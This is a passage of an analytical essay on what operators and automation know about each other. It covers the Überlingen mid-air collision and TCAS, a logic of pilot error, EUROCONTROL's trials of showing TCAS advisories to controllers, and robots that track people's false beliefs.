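| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev begins to descend. At the same moment, TCAS advises its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. |
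| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

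The controller did not know that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend. The investigators wrote that he "could not know about the TCAS advice", because aircraft did not transmit it to the ground automatically. In their view, his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned to another screen to deal with an Airbus approaching a nearby airport.

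TCAS had no information that the controller had told the Tupolev to descend, because he gave the instruction by voice radio. It based its advice on the heights of the two aircraft, which differed by about 50 feet, with the Boeing slightly lower. A system designed to receive and use the controller's instruction could have advised the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb.

The accident therefore involves both kinds of requirement. The operator requirement would have been for the controller to know what advice TCAS had issued. The reverse requirement would have been for TCAS to receive the controller's instruction, and perhaps also information about which of the two conflicting orders the Tupolev crew intended to follow.

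TCAS did have an indirect way of detecting that a crew was not following its advice. It could reverse the advice mid-manoeuvre, so that the aircraft that had been told to climb would now descend. But it allowed a reversal only if several conditions were met, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. Both aircraft were descending almost together, so the conditions were not met.

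The Tupolev crew had heard both orders. "It says: 'climb'", the copilot said, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. They did not know that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend. They could have inferred this from the rule that TCAS gives the two crews complementary advice, but the investigators found that they had not taken the rule into account. The aircraft's manual was inconsistent, prohibiting manoeuvres contrary to TCAS in one paragraph and calling air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions in another. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had not practised with the system in a simulator.

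BFU's main answer was a rule that crews must follow TCAS immediately, whatever the controller has said, and then report the manoeuvre to him. Under this rule, TCAS does not need information about the controller's instructions, because they no longer affect what the crew should do. The controller still needs to know about the TCAS advice, because he may otherwise keep giving instructions that contradict it.

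Under the international procedure, controllers were already not supposed to try to influence an aircraft's flight path after its crew had reported TCAS advice. By the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, a rule against giving instructions while advice is active would require the controller to know, each time he instructed a crew, that no advice was active. The actual rule required him only to respond to a report, which he could do with a radio. This left an unprotected interval between the advice and the report. At Überlingen it lasted 23 of the 36 seconds between the advice and the collision. The Boeing's copilot was away from his seat when the advice came, leaving the captain alone at the controls, and the controller's repeated instruction to the Tupolev was occupying the frequency.

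The report recommends closing this interval by developing a link that would send the advice to controllers automatically, and researchers have since tested the idea. The link would have helped only if the controller had acted on it at once. The investigators doubted that he could have worked out a safe instruction even if he had recognised that both aircraft were descending. But the repetition of his instruction confirmed the Tupolev crew in their decision, and he could have avoided repeating it if he had known of the advice within a few seconds.

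He also did not know that technicians working on the radar system that night had switched off a visual warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. As with the brake-fluid light whose bulb can burn out, the absence of a warning was not evidence that all was well.

### A logic for errors of this kind

In several of these accidents, people lacked a fact and did not know they lacked it. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, believed they knew the valve's position. Ahrenbach and Goodloe developed a formal logic, called agent safety logic, to analyse a family of aviation accidents in which a single pilot makes this type of error. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2018) extended it to situations in which information changes over time. The aim is to infer, from an unsafe action, which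 safety-critical information the pilot was missing. He wrote the logic in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and applied it to case studies.

The error can be written as ¬K_h p ∧ ¬K_h ¬K_h p, which means that the pilot does not know *p* and does not know that he does not know it. This is impossible under the definition of knowledge that Moses and Shamo use. Suppose a pilot does not know *p*. Then *p* is false at some moment that he cannot distinguish from the present. He has the same local state at every moment he cannot distinguish from the present, so at each of them he is also unable to rule out the moment when *p* is false, and does not know *p*. Since "he does not know *p*" is true at all of these moments, he knows that he does not know *p*.

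A logic of pilot error has to give up this property. Consider two situations on an approach, one normal and one faulty, and let *p* be "the autothrottle has the correct height", which is true only in the normal situation. Suppose that in the normal situation the pilot considers only that situation possible, but in the faulty one he considers both possible.

| Situation | Situations he considers possible | Does he know *p*? | Does he know that he does not know *p*? |
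|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Yes | No, because he does know it |
| Faulty | Normal and faulty | No | No, because he might be in the normal situation, where he knows it |

The second row is the error. The drawback is that "know" is used more loosely. The pilot in the normal situation counts as knowing that the height is correct, although he would feel just as sure if it were wrong. This sense describes confident pilots well, but it would be a poor test for a display, since a designer needs to know whether the pilot could tell the two situations apart.

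In a simplified case, we can infer a missing fact from an unsafe action. Suppose an action is safe only if *p* is true, and a pilot takes it only if he believes he knows *p*. If he takes it when *p* is false, he does not know *p*. As long as his beliefs are consistent, he also does not know that he does not know *p*, because knowing that would require him to believe it, and he believes he knows *p*.

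The assumption that the operator believes he knows *p* fits the operators at Three Mile Island and the controller in Zurich, who was sure that he had solved the problem. It does not fit the Lion Air pilots, who cannot have believed that they knew what MCAS held, because they had never heard of it. The formula ¬K_h p ∧ ¬K_h ¬K_h p is true in both cases, but the remedies differ. Operators with a false belief about a valve need a better indicator, while pilots who have never heard of a function first need to be told that it exists. The logic also covers only the facts that someone has listed as relevant to safety, and after an accident investigators can write that list knowing which fact mattered.

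### How far accident reports can be trusted on this question

The Dutch Safety Board discussed this problem of hindsight in its report. It wrote that once investigators know events ended badly, they quickly look for bad assessments and decisions that could have led there. They should instead examine what the crew did and said as events unfolded, without knowledge of the outcome. This is especially hard when judging what the crew knew. The reading of −8 feet is the most important number in the report, but in the cockpit it was one fault among many things to attend to, on a display whose other readings seemed normal.

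Reconstructing events separately for each person reduces the problem. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, re-analysed the collision for the US and European aviation authorities, beginning with a more detailed timeline from the perspective of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline can establish that a fact had not reached someone by a certain second, but not what they would have done with it.

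Accidents also have many causes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. They defined a contributing factor as any action, omission, event or condition "which, if eliminated", would have made a difference (reproduced in World of Aviation, 2019). By this definition, a missing fact can be a cause without being the main one. At Überlingen, the investigators also blamed the airspace company for tolerating a single controller at night, and the telephone line he needed was out of order. In Amsterdam, the aircraft joined its descent path from above, which hid the loss of thrust, and the captain was teaching while flying.

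It is more useful for a designer to ask whether supplying the missing fact would have prevented the accident. Investigators can answer this only by reasoning about what might have happened, unless a later flight provides something like a test. Among these cases, the Ethiopian crash comes closest, because pilots had by then received instructions about MCAS. It was an imperfect test because a written notice does not ensure that pilots know its contents in the cockpit, and investigators still disagree about how the crew should have responded.

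The most serious weakness is that investigators seldom examine flights that end safely. Suppose that pilots lacked a fact in nine out of ten accidents. If pilots also lack it on nine out of ten ordinary flights, lacking it makes no difference to the risk. A designer needs both proportions to tell whether the gap is evidence against the design, and accident reports give only the first.

There is good evidence that the same gaps often do no harm. Shortly before the Amsterdam accident, two Turkish Airlines crews had comparable altimeter faults and landed safely. The crews did not report the faults because they could not be reproduced on the ground and did not recur on the return flight. Boeing's safety reviewers had discussed two cases in 2004 in which the autothrottle went into its landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. They concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots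 had enough warnings to intervene. Wang and Pinto observe that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator this way, as a safeguard against the machine's hazards and not as someone who can also fail.

The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on the flight before the crash, but that crew landed. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided eighteen months before Überlingen, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time. The Swiss Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen's *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680* documents another encounter, in which TCAS issued its advice while a crew was still reading back the controller's instruction to descend. Both crews reported their advice by radio, and the aircraft passed each other.

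Safe outcomes show that a missing fact usually causes an accident only in combination with other problems, since the Dutch Safety Board wrote that the same factors, and even some combinations of them, occur somewhere in the world every day. Safe outcomes also show how long a gap in knowledge can go unnoticed. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from its cockpit crews in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters or the autothrottle's landing mode.

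Official reports can also be shaped by the parties to an investigation. Citing the New York Times, Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* describes expert analyses, then unavailable to the public, that blamed the Amsterdam accident on Boeing's "risky design choices" more than the final report did. The final report did criticise Boeing, but its statement of the cause also stresses the crew's failure to monitor the speed. Stressing the crew's monitoring over the aircraft's design suggests that the necessary facts were on display.

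A study that classified many accidents by which fact the operator or the automation lacked would help show how common these gaps are. The Dutch report cites research by the American, British and Australian authorities on pilots' poor knowledge of automated flight control, which shows that the problem goes beyond one airline. But that research covers pilots' general knowledge and does not give the share of accidents in which a missing fact was decisive. Even a complete count of accidents would need a comparison with safe flights.

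Flight recorders could provide that comparison, since they register a fault whether or not anyone reports it. Investigators who examined recorded data from other airlines found that one of the radio altimeters had given false readings several times as often as pilots had reported. Their data can show how often the automation acted on a false value, but not whether the crew knew it was doing so.

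## Experiments: what changes when operators are shown what the automation knows

Accident investigators can seldom establish whether a missing fact would have changed what an operator did, but experimenters can test this by putting people in the same situation with and without the fact. Most of these experiments vary the transparency of the operator's display, meaning how much it shows of the automation's state, reasoning and forecasts.

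### Three levels and two kinds of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model developed by Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes its three levels. The model adapts Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them, and projects what will happen next. Chen's model applies the same steps to the machine, and its levels describe which of them the display reveals. The levels are easiest to see in the MD-88 climb that Rushby analysed, just after the captain's adjustment removed the last thing that would have stopped the aircraft at 5,000 feet.

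| Level | What the display shows | In the MD-88 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and plan | It is climbing at the new rate, and the capture is not armed. |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Levelling off disarmed the capture, and the adjustment then ended the levelling off. |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, and how likely they are | It will climb past 5,000 feet. |

The captain's display showed only part of level 1, the window that had gone blank. To infer from that that the aircraft would not stop, he needed a rule he either had not learned or did not think of. A level 3 display would have shown him the conclusion, which is a large advantage for an operator who can reason only a step or two at a time. But a machine's forecast is only a value it holds, so it can be false.

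In 2013 Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force researcher, drew a different distinction, between two kinds of information that a robot can show a person. He used "robot-to-human transparency" for information about the robot itself, such as its purpose, its current task and how it reaches decisions. He used "robot-of-human transparency" for the robot's estimate of the person's state, for instance that she is overloaded or is handling a certain part of the job.

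In the lane-closure model, a dashboard message that the lane ahead is closed belongs to the first kind. The light that confirms the driver's acknowledgement belongs to the second, because it concerns what the car knows about her. Outside the model, a machine's estimate of a person is often wrong, which is a good reason to display it. If a driver has just looked up from her phone and sees that the car has classed her as attentive, she can correct the mistake or at least allow for it. Chen's levels and the experiments below concern the first kind.

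### How to tell whether a display has helped

In a typical experiment, operators do the same task with two or more versions of a display. Researchers often make the versions cumulative, so that one shows level 1, the next adds level 2, and the last adds level 3. A difference in results between the last two versions could come from the level 3 forecasts or from the operator having more to read. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* reviews studies of how transparency affects operators' performance, response time, situation awareness, workload and perceived usability of the system.

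An operator's performance can improve even if she gets no better at judging the automation. Suppose that a software agent proposes plans, that eight out of ten are good, and that the operator accepts or rejects each one. If she cannot tell good plans from bad and accepts 70 per cent of them at random, she makes the right choice 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If a more detailed display then makes every plan look convincing and she accepts them all, her score rises to 80 per cent. Scoring the trials with bad plans separately reveals the problem, because she used to reject 30 per cent of those plans and now rejects none.

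Researchers therefore distinguish misuse, which is accepting automation's bad advice, from disuse, which is rejecting its good advice. For the same reason, trust should go up when the machine is reliable and down when it isn't, which they call calibration, so a rise in trust is not a success in itself.

A display can reduce misuse only if it looks different for good and bad advice, or if it lets the operator notice a conflict with something she already knows. The second possibility is the main argument for showing the automation's reasoning. If a route planner shows that its route depends on a certain bridge, an operator who has heard on the radio that the bridge is closed can reject the route. Barnes and colleagues describe the purpose of Chen's model as letting operators compare the agent's picture of the world with their own. An operator with no independent information about the bridge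 gains much less from seeing the planner's reasons.

### Planning agents and ships' navigators

Barnes and colleagues summarise three tests of the model in military tasks: defending a perimeter, supporting infantry, and planning a convoy's route. Transparency reduced both misuse and disuse. Operators' trust stayed the same or rose as the display revealed more, even when it revealed that the agent's picture did not match the real world. Barnes and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent can still be useful if it gives the operator enough information to recognise its limits.

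They also acknowledge that each trial was "a frozen slice of time", so nothing the operator decided in one trial affected the next. In a supervisor's work, earlier decisions usually do affect later ones. In one of their examples, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, and the robot falls behind schedule while the need for surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then assess its new plan, or she can propose sending an aircraft and have the agent assess that. Displays that help her judge a single plan may not help her notice later that the plan no longer suits the situation.

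Results from civilian shipping are similar. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in autonomous collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. In the wider literature, more transparency can also go with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher reported workload. How much transparency helps depends on the kind of work and on what each display's designers took "reasoning" to mean.

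Showing operators a system's reasons is harder when the system uses machine learning. An autopilot's reasons are rules that an engineer wrote, so a display can state them directly. Barnes and colleagues note that deep learning is notoriously opaque and may need an extra layer of software to make its results intelligible. If the explanation the operator reads from that layer can differ from what actually produced the decision, then "the reason on the screen is the reason the system acted on" is a false rule in the sense of Moses and Shamo, and a display that seems to provide level 2 is unsound. An experiment would detect this only if it included cases where the displayed reason differs from the actual one.

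### Showing controllers what TCAS has advised

In 2003 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, began studying whether controllers' screens should display TCAS advice, which the Überlingen investigators recommended sending to controllers automatically. In the first experiment, that November, 30 controllers from ten European centres watched replays of traffic, some of which showed the advice. EUROCONTROL reported that most of the controllers saw clear benefits, but a test of how well they understood the situation gave no clear evidence that the display had improved their understanding.

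Watching a replay is not much like a controller's job, so the second experiment had controllers handle simulated traffic themselves. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes it in detail. Twelve controllers from four centres worked in pairs, with an executive controller instructing the aircraft and a planning controller coordinating with neighbouring sectors. Each pair completed eight runs, taking turns in the two roles. In half the runs, an arrow beside each aircraft showed the direction TCAS had advised. In the other half, the controllers learned of the advice only when the pilot reported it by radio. The experimenters also varied whether the pilot reported the advice at once or waited until the conflict was over.

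TCAS advice is rare because controllers normally keep aircraft apart. To produce it in every run, EUROCONTROL had experts play the pilots and create the conflicts. In 25 of the 48 runs, TCAS gave advice because an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned level and had not yet levelled off. In the other 23, a pilot or controller had made a mistake.

| Outcome | Advice displayed (24 runs) | Not displayed (24 runs) |
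|---|---|---|
| Instructions that contradicted the advice | 0 | 2 |
| Runs in which aircraft later came too close | 8 | 8 |
| Runs in which the controller told pilots about nearby traffic | 5 | 12 |
| Late or wrong answers to unrelated requests from pilots | 5 of 38 | 8 of 42 |

The first row matters most for safety, but EUROCONTROL rightly said that its counts were too small to support a conclusion. If the display had no effect, both contradictory instructions would still fall in the runs without it about one time in four. The details of the two cases are also discouraging. In both, the controller was trying to keep the aircraft away from a third one, and in one of them the controller gave the instruction after the pilot had already reported the TCAS advice.

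In one of EUROCONTROL's tests of the controllers' knowledge, both controllers answered ten questions from memory after each run, including which aircraft were involved, what levels they had been cleared to, and which way TCAS had sent them. Overall, the display made no significant difference to the scores (F(1,11) = 1.30, p = 0.28). When the researchers separated the runs by cause, they found that controllers remembered the situation better with the display after a pilot's or controller's mistake (t(11) = 2.71, p = 0.02). The gain was about 0.8 standard deviations of the differences between each controller's scores with and without the display. When the cause was a fast climb or descent, the display made no significant difference.

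This pattern is plausible because a mistake means that someone's picture of the traffic is wrong, which is when new information is most useful. But the experimenters could not assign the causes evenly in advance, and the two members of a pair took the memory test after the same run, so their scores were not fully independent. The result would need repeating before anyone based a decision on it.

The controllers' own ratings did not match the memory test. They rated their overall awareness no higher with the display than without it. After each run with the display, they also rated whether it had helped them understand the situation. Of these ratings, 19 were at the low end of the scale, 22 at the high end and 6 in the middle. Neither the controller's role nor the timing of the pilot's report explained the split.

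The display had no effect on reported workload either. The researchers also measured workload indirectly by counting aircraft that entered the next sector before the controller had handed them over, on the theory that busy controllers neglect low-priority tasks first. These late handovers were three times as common after mistakes as after fast climbs and descents. With the display, they were somewhat more frequent after mistakes and somewhat less frequent in the other runs, but neither difference was statistically significant.

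EUROCONTROL's experimental report found no sign that the display drew controllers' attention away from other aircraft, but the agency's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* (2007) says that better understanding "potentially occurred at the expense of" attention to other, lower-priority aircraft. The experiment cannot settle which is right, because controllers answered most of the unrelated requests promptly and correctly in both conditions, so the requests were too easy to reveal a modest loss of attention.

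Significantly fewer controllers passed on information about nearby traffic when they had the display (p = 0.04). The researchers had planned to count passing it on as good performance. Discussions with controllers and pilots during the experiment changed their minds, because a crew following TCAS advice is already busy and a controller may describe the other aircraft wrongly. They suggested that people who share a display need to talk less. That may be true, but they reached this interpretation after controllers had done worse with the display on the original measure.

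### The dispute over adopting the display

The main argument for the display is that pilots' reports are unreliable. Doris Dehn, a psychologist at EUROCONTROL, made this argument in the agency's safety magazine, HindSight (2008). In Swiss incident reports from 1999 to 2003, pilots reported only 28 per cent of TCAS advisories correctly and in time, and never reported another 28 per cent. She thought training would help but could not solve the problem, because a crew avoiding a collision has more urgent things to do than talk. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, took the same side in *ACAS Improvements* (2003), which asked for measures that would let controllers recognise when an aircraft had received TCAS advice.

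An automatic link would also inform the controller sooner. In a mathematical model that EUROCONTROL commissioned, an en-route controller learned of the advice 30 seconds after the pilot on average. With the link, the controller would know within 9 seconds in 95 per cent of cases. At Überlingen the controller repeated his instruction 7 seconds after the advice, so even this link might have been too slow to prevent the repetition.

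Auld (2015), an officer of IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, explained the federation's opposition in *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea*. He argued that a pilot who reports TCAS advice confirms that the advice exists, that the crew is following it, and that the aircraft is therefore leaving its assigned path. In his view, an automatic message confirms none of this, because it could be spurious, and even a genuine one does not show what the crew is doing.

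How strong this objection is depends on what the controller is supposed to do with the information. The international ban on interfering starts when the pilot reports the TCAS advice or, as Dehn points out, when the aircraft leaves its clearance "in compliance with" it. An arrow on the controller's screen doesn't show that either has happened. If the controller takes the arrow to mean that the pilots have taken over, but the crew ignores TCAS, nobody is separating two aircraft on a collision course. Several controllers in the experiment raised this danger. They also feared being blamed if they saw a crew disobeying TCAS and said nothing.

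A narrower rule would forbid a controller to give an instruction that contradicts the advice, whether or not the crew is following it. To comply, the controller needs to know only that there is advice and which direction it gives, and the display shows both. Dehn similarly says that the direction alone makes a contradictory instruction unlikely. But there may be advice even when the screen is blank, because the message may be on its way or may have failed to arrive. The advice can also reverse while the display still shows the old arrow.

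Auld also objected that TCAS was designed to be independent of every system on the ground, and that involving more people in a last-second warning would create more chances for confusion. He argued that the strongest reason for the display had lapsed because controllers had become much less inclined to interfere since TCAS was introduced. He preferred to connect TCAS to the autopilot, as Airbus had done, so that aircraft would follow the advice promptly and accurately. That removes much of the doubt about whether a crew will comply, which would make the display more trustworthy, but it doesn't tell the controller what the aircraft is about to do.

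A safety assessment for EUROCONTROL found a net benefit if the system met a list of safety requirements. It also identified problems that would be difficult to remove, such as false messages and disagreements between the pilot's report and the display. But the assessment relied on the participants' judgement and had no operational data. When EUROCONTROL presented the results to its advisory teams, one asked for more research, and another advised caution and asked the agency to limit its spending.

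Adoption has since outpaced the evidence. *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, reports that as of April 2015 several air traffic organisations had decided to use the display, each with its own procedures and level of detail, although there were no international provisions for it. But the UK's aviation regulator had asked the national provider not to use the function that came with the provider's systems.

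SKYbrary also says the simulations provided evidence that the display can make controllers less likely to instruct aircraft that are following TCAS advice, and Dehn wrote that it "decreased the number of contradictory clearances". Both statements are based on the same two instructions, from which EUROCONTROL's own researchers had declined to draw a firm conclusion.

### Why a displayed fact may not become knowledge

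In the formal model, a fact on the display is part of the operator's local state as soon as it appears. The TCAS experiment shows that this assumption can fail in several places.

First, controllers can misread the display. Seven of the twelve controllers said that the TCAS information had confused them at least once. Labels overlapped where aircraft were close together, which is where TCAS gives advice. Some controllers thought the horizontal bar for "adjust your vertical speed" meant that the aircraft was flying level. Brooker's *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems* recommends making the display as simple as safety allows, preferably on an existing type of screen. EUROCONTROL added that the less often controllers would see a symbol, the more self-explanatory it has to be. Designers can use interface minimisation to work out which distinctions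 a display must make, but not to predict whether a busy person will read the symbols correctly.

Controllers also have to learn to leave the aircraft alone when they see this warning. One pair pointed out that most other warnings on their screens call for action. A controller who reacts as usual might do what this one is meant to prevent.

According to Auld, about two-thirds of TCAS advisories in busy airspace involve aircraft that are about to level off and usually do not need to leave their assigned path. Many controllers regard these advisories as nuisances, and some in the experiment worried that they would become insensitive to the serious ones. The memory test showed no benefit in these cases. They made up only about half the runs, so the average benefit in real traffic would probably be smaller than the experiment suggests.

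Over-reliance differs in that the operator reads the display correctly but concludes too much from it. For example, a controller may take an arrow to mean that the crew is obeying, or an operator may accept a plan because its explanation is long and detailed. Workload encourages over-reliance because checking a display against other evidence takes time, and controllers reported the heaviest workload in the runs that needed the most checking. Distinguishing "advised to climb" from "climbing" on the display would help more than enlarging the arrow.

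Some people know the fact and still act against it, like the controller who had heard the pilot's report. His instruction was aimed at a second problem, the third aircraft. Displaying the fact on a screen might have reminded him of it at the right moment, but a single case in the experiment was not enough to show this. Barnes and colleagues cite a related argument by the psychologist Nancy Cooke that good teamwork depends more on effective interaction than on extensive shared knowledge.

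### What simulators cannot settle

The controllers saw one TCAS event in every run, so they could expect the next one. In real traffic, a controller may go a very long time without one, and might not notice the arrow or remember what it means. Before the experiment, EUROCONTROL had also reminded the controllers of the rule against instructing aircraft that are following TCAS advice, so the two contradictory instructions probably understate how often controllers would break the rule in ordinary work. The experiment also included no false or missing messages, which would do most to undermine trust in the display.

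TCAS advisories are hard to study under realistic conditions because controllers are good at preventing the conflicts that trigger them, so an experimenter has to let controllers fail or arrange the failure. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report*, from the European Union's air traffic research programme, describes a simulation of the display that had to include an unrealistic number of advisories. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that simulations in Langen, Germany, confirmed that the display was feasible but were inconclusive about its contribution to safety and the best procedure for using it. Licu (2015), in *Why Display TCAS Resolution Advisories at Controller Working Positions*, wrote that no study had demonstrated convincing benefits.

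EUROCONTROL's experiment was too small to show whether the display made controllers less likely to contradict TCAS. Without the display, they contradicted it in 2 of 24 runs, or about 8 per cent. An experiment would need more than 500 runs with the display and as many without to detect a halving of this rate by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect). At eight runs per pair of controllers, that would require over 130 pairs, whereas EUROCONTROL had six.

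Researchers therefore measure something more frequent, such as memory, response time or ratings of trust, and hope that it correlates with safety. The measures in the TCAS experiment disagreed, which shows the risk of relying on such substitutes. The display improved memory after mistakes, but the controllers' ratings of their awareness did not change, and aircraft later came too close in the same number of runs in both conditions.

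Recordings of actual operations are an alternative to simulator experiments, and EUROCONTROL proposed collecting them from its existing radar stations. Radar and radio recordings from thousands of flights can show how soon pilots reported the advice and whether controllers then contradicted it. Researchers could compare air traffic organisations that have the display with those that do not, though the organisations also differ in traffic, training and procedures. Like flight-recorder data, the recordings would not show what a person had noticed. Experimenters can test that in a simulator by stopping the traffic and asking the controller.

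## Experiments: machines that keep track of what a person knows

During work, a machine that needs to know what a person knows usually has to estimate it from what she could see, what she has done and what others have told her.

The main argument for building such machines comes from the study of teamwork. Gary Klein, David Woods, Paul Feltovich and Jeffrey Bradshaw argue that joint work depends on common ground, which requires each party to keep track of what the other knows. When two people carry a table down some stairs, the one facing forwards calls out the last step because he knows his partner can't see it. If a machine took his place and didn't keep track of what she knew, it would have to announce every step or none.

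Devin, Milliez and colleagues (2016), in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture*, drew on research into how people act together to list the skills a robot would need. Partners need a shared goal and an agreed plan, and each must have an idea of what the other knows and can do. They also have to identify the things the other refers to, which is harder for a robot than for a person. A robot's sensors give a mug's position as three coordinates and three angles, while a person says the mug is on the kitchen table. The robot has to turn its measurements into statements like this before it can compare its picture of the room with the person's.

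An obvious objection to having machines track what a person knows is that they do it badly. Devin and colleagues wrote in 2016 that robots were still far from fluid joint action with people. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, wrote that robots that had passed tests of reasoning about beliefs depended on handcrafted variables, and that noise and errors easily disrupted them. A bad estimate can also do more harm than none. If the machine on the stairs wrongly infers that its partner has seen the last step, it won't call out the step when she most needs to hear it.

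The objection is weaker against the reverse requirements that follow from a specification, because these are narrow. A car that may hand over control only to a driver who knows about a lane closure needs to estimate whether she knows about the closure, not everything she knows. Whether even a narrow estimate is useful depends on how accurate it is and on whether people do better when a machine acts on it, and most of the experiments address only one of these questions.

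### From what a person could see to what she believes

Psychologists use a story to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally's belief can differ from the facts will say Sally will look in the basket. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that experimenters also ask where the toy is now and where it was at first, so that a child who has lost track of the toy does not pass by luck.

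A robot can pass a version of this test by keeping one list of facts from its own sensors and another list for each person of what it takes that person to believe. Devin and colleagues describe a system that generates facts such as "the mug is next to the bottle" and works out what each person can see and reach. When a fact changes, the robot updates a person's list only if that person could have perceived the change. Otherwise it keeps the old entry, an assumption that Yuan and colleagues call the principle of inertia. If the toy is moved from the basket to the box while Sally is out of the room, the robot's own list has the toy in the box and Sally's list still has it in the basket.

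Sally's list also helps the robot interpret what she does. If she opens an empty cupboard, she may be looking for cups that used to be there, and a robot that assumed she knew it was empty would misjudge her purpose. Devin and colleagues therefore calculate what a rational person with her estimated beliefs would do to pursue each possible goal. They also report that conversations with a robot were more efficient and succeeded more often when the dialogue system used these separate lists.

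Each entry on a person's list is a held value, and it can be wrong in two ways. Someone facing the table while Anne moves the toy may be thinking about something else and miss the move, so the robot wrongly records that she knows about it. Or a friend may phone Sally to tell her the toy has moved, so the robot's list still contains a false belief that she no longer has. The first error leads the robot to say nothing when the person needs the information, and the second leads it to tell her something she already knows.

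Yuan and colleagues measured how accurate such lists are when a system has only camera images. They used four cameras to film eight scenes in which three people handled 12 to 16 cups, some of them identical. They then asked the system 200 questions about where a certain person thought a certain cup was. It answered 81 per cent correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a program that picked at random among cups of the same kind. On 100 questions about simpler scenes filmed with one camera, the system scored 94 per cent and random guessing scored 46 per cent.

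Some of the errors probably came from tracking objects rather than from reasoning about people, since a system that has lost track of an object is unlikely to identify who saw it move. When Yuan and colleagues asked 2,000 questions about where objects actually were, the system was right 98 per cent of the time for objects that nobody had touched, but only 82 per cent of the time for those that people had handled three times.

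Random guessing is also too weak a comparison for the 94 per cent. The system scored 94 per cent on questions where the person's belief was true and 93 per cent where it was false. Together with the scores for random guessing, these percentages imply that only about 15 of the 100 questions involved a false belief, and that the system got one of those wrong. A system that tracked every object perfectly but assumed that everyone always knew the facts would have got all of the false-belief questions wrong and scored about 85 per cent. The benefit of tracking what people know therefore depends on how often they are wrong.

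Other systems learn to predict behaviour from examples. Mao and colleagues describe tests in which a simulated agent that prefers blue objects moves around a grid. The experimenter swaps the objects while the agent is elsewhere, and the model has to predict where the agent will go. According to a critic they cite, one such model, ToMnet, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn the same way. A programmer can look up what a simulated agent "believes", so success in these tests is weak evidence that a model can track what a tired technician believes. Mao and colleagues add that the field had no standard tests, which made models hard to compare.

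None of these tests shows that people perform better with such a machine. In one of Yuan and colleagues' scenes, a man reaches for a milk box without knowing that somebody has emptied it. The system correctly chose the full box as the one to give him, but it only had to name the box, and he received no help. The test therefore doesn't show whether he would have welcomed the full box or wondered why the robot was interfering.

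### Correcting only the beliefs that matter

A robot that has estimated its partner's beliefs still has to decide what to say. Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami, roboticists at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, developed a method for deciding this, which Devin and colleagues summarise. The robot estimates whether each partner is aware of the current plan, which actions she knows have happened and which she thinks remain. If a mistaken belief could disrupt the plan, for example if she does not realise it is her turn, the robot gives her the missing information. The system also records which tasks she knows how to do, so the robot explains only the others.

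To decide whether a person's belief could disrupt the plan, a robot can compare what she would do next if she acted on it with what she would do if she knew the facts. The robot speaks only if the two actions differ. Suppose a robot and a person are cooking dinner, and she goes to the pantry for spices. While she is away, the robot puts the vegetables in the pan, seasons them and returns the knife to its drawer. She still has to mix in the spices and serve the meal.

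| What she missed | What she believes on her return | Effect on what she does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vegetables are in the pan. | They are in the pan, because she can see them. | None | Says nothing |
| The vegetables are seasoned. | They are not seasoned yet. | She waits when she could serve. | Tells her |
| The knife is in the drawer. | It is still beside the sink. | None, because she has nothing left to cut. | Says nothing |

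Her belief about the knife is false, but the robot does not correct it. The robot has to reconsider this if the plan changes. If a guest arrives and she decides to slice some bread, she will look for the knife beside the sink and lose time.

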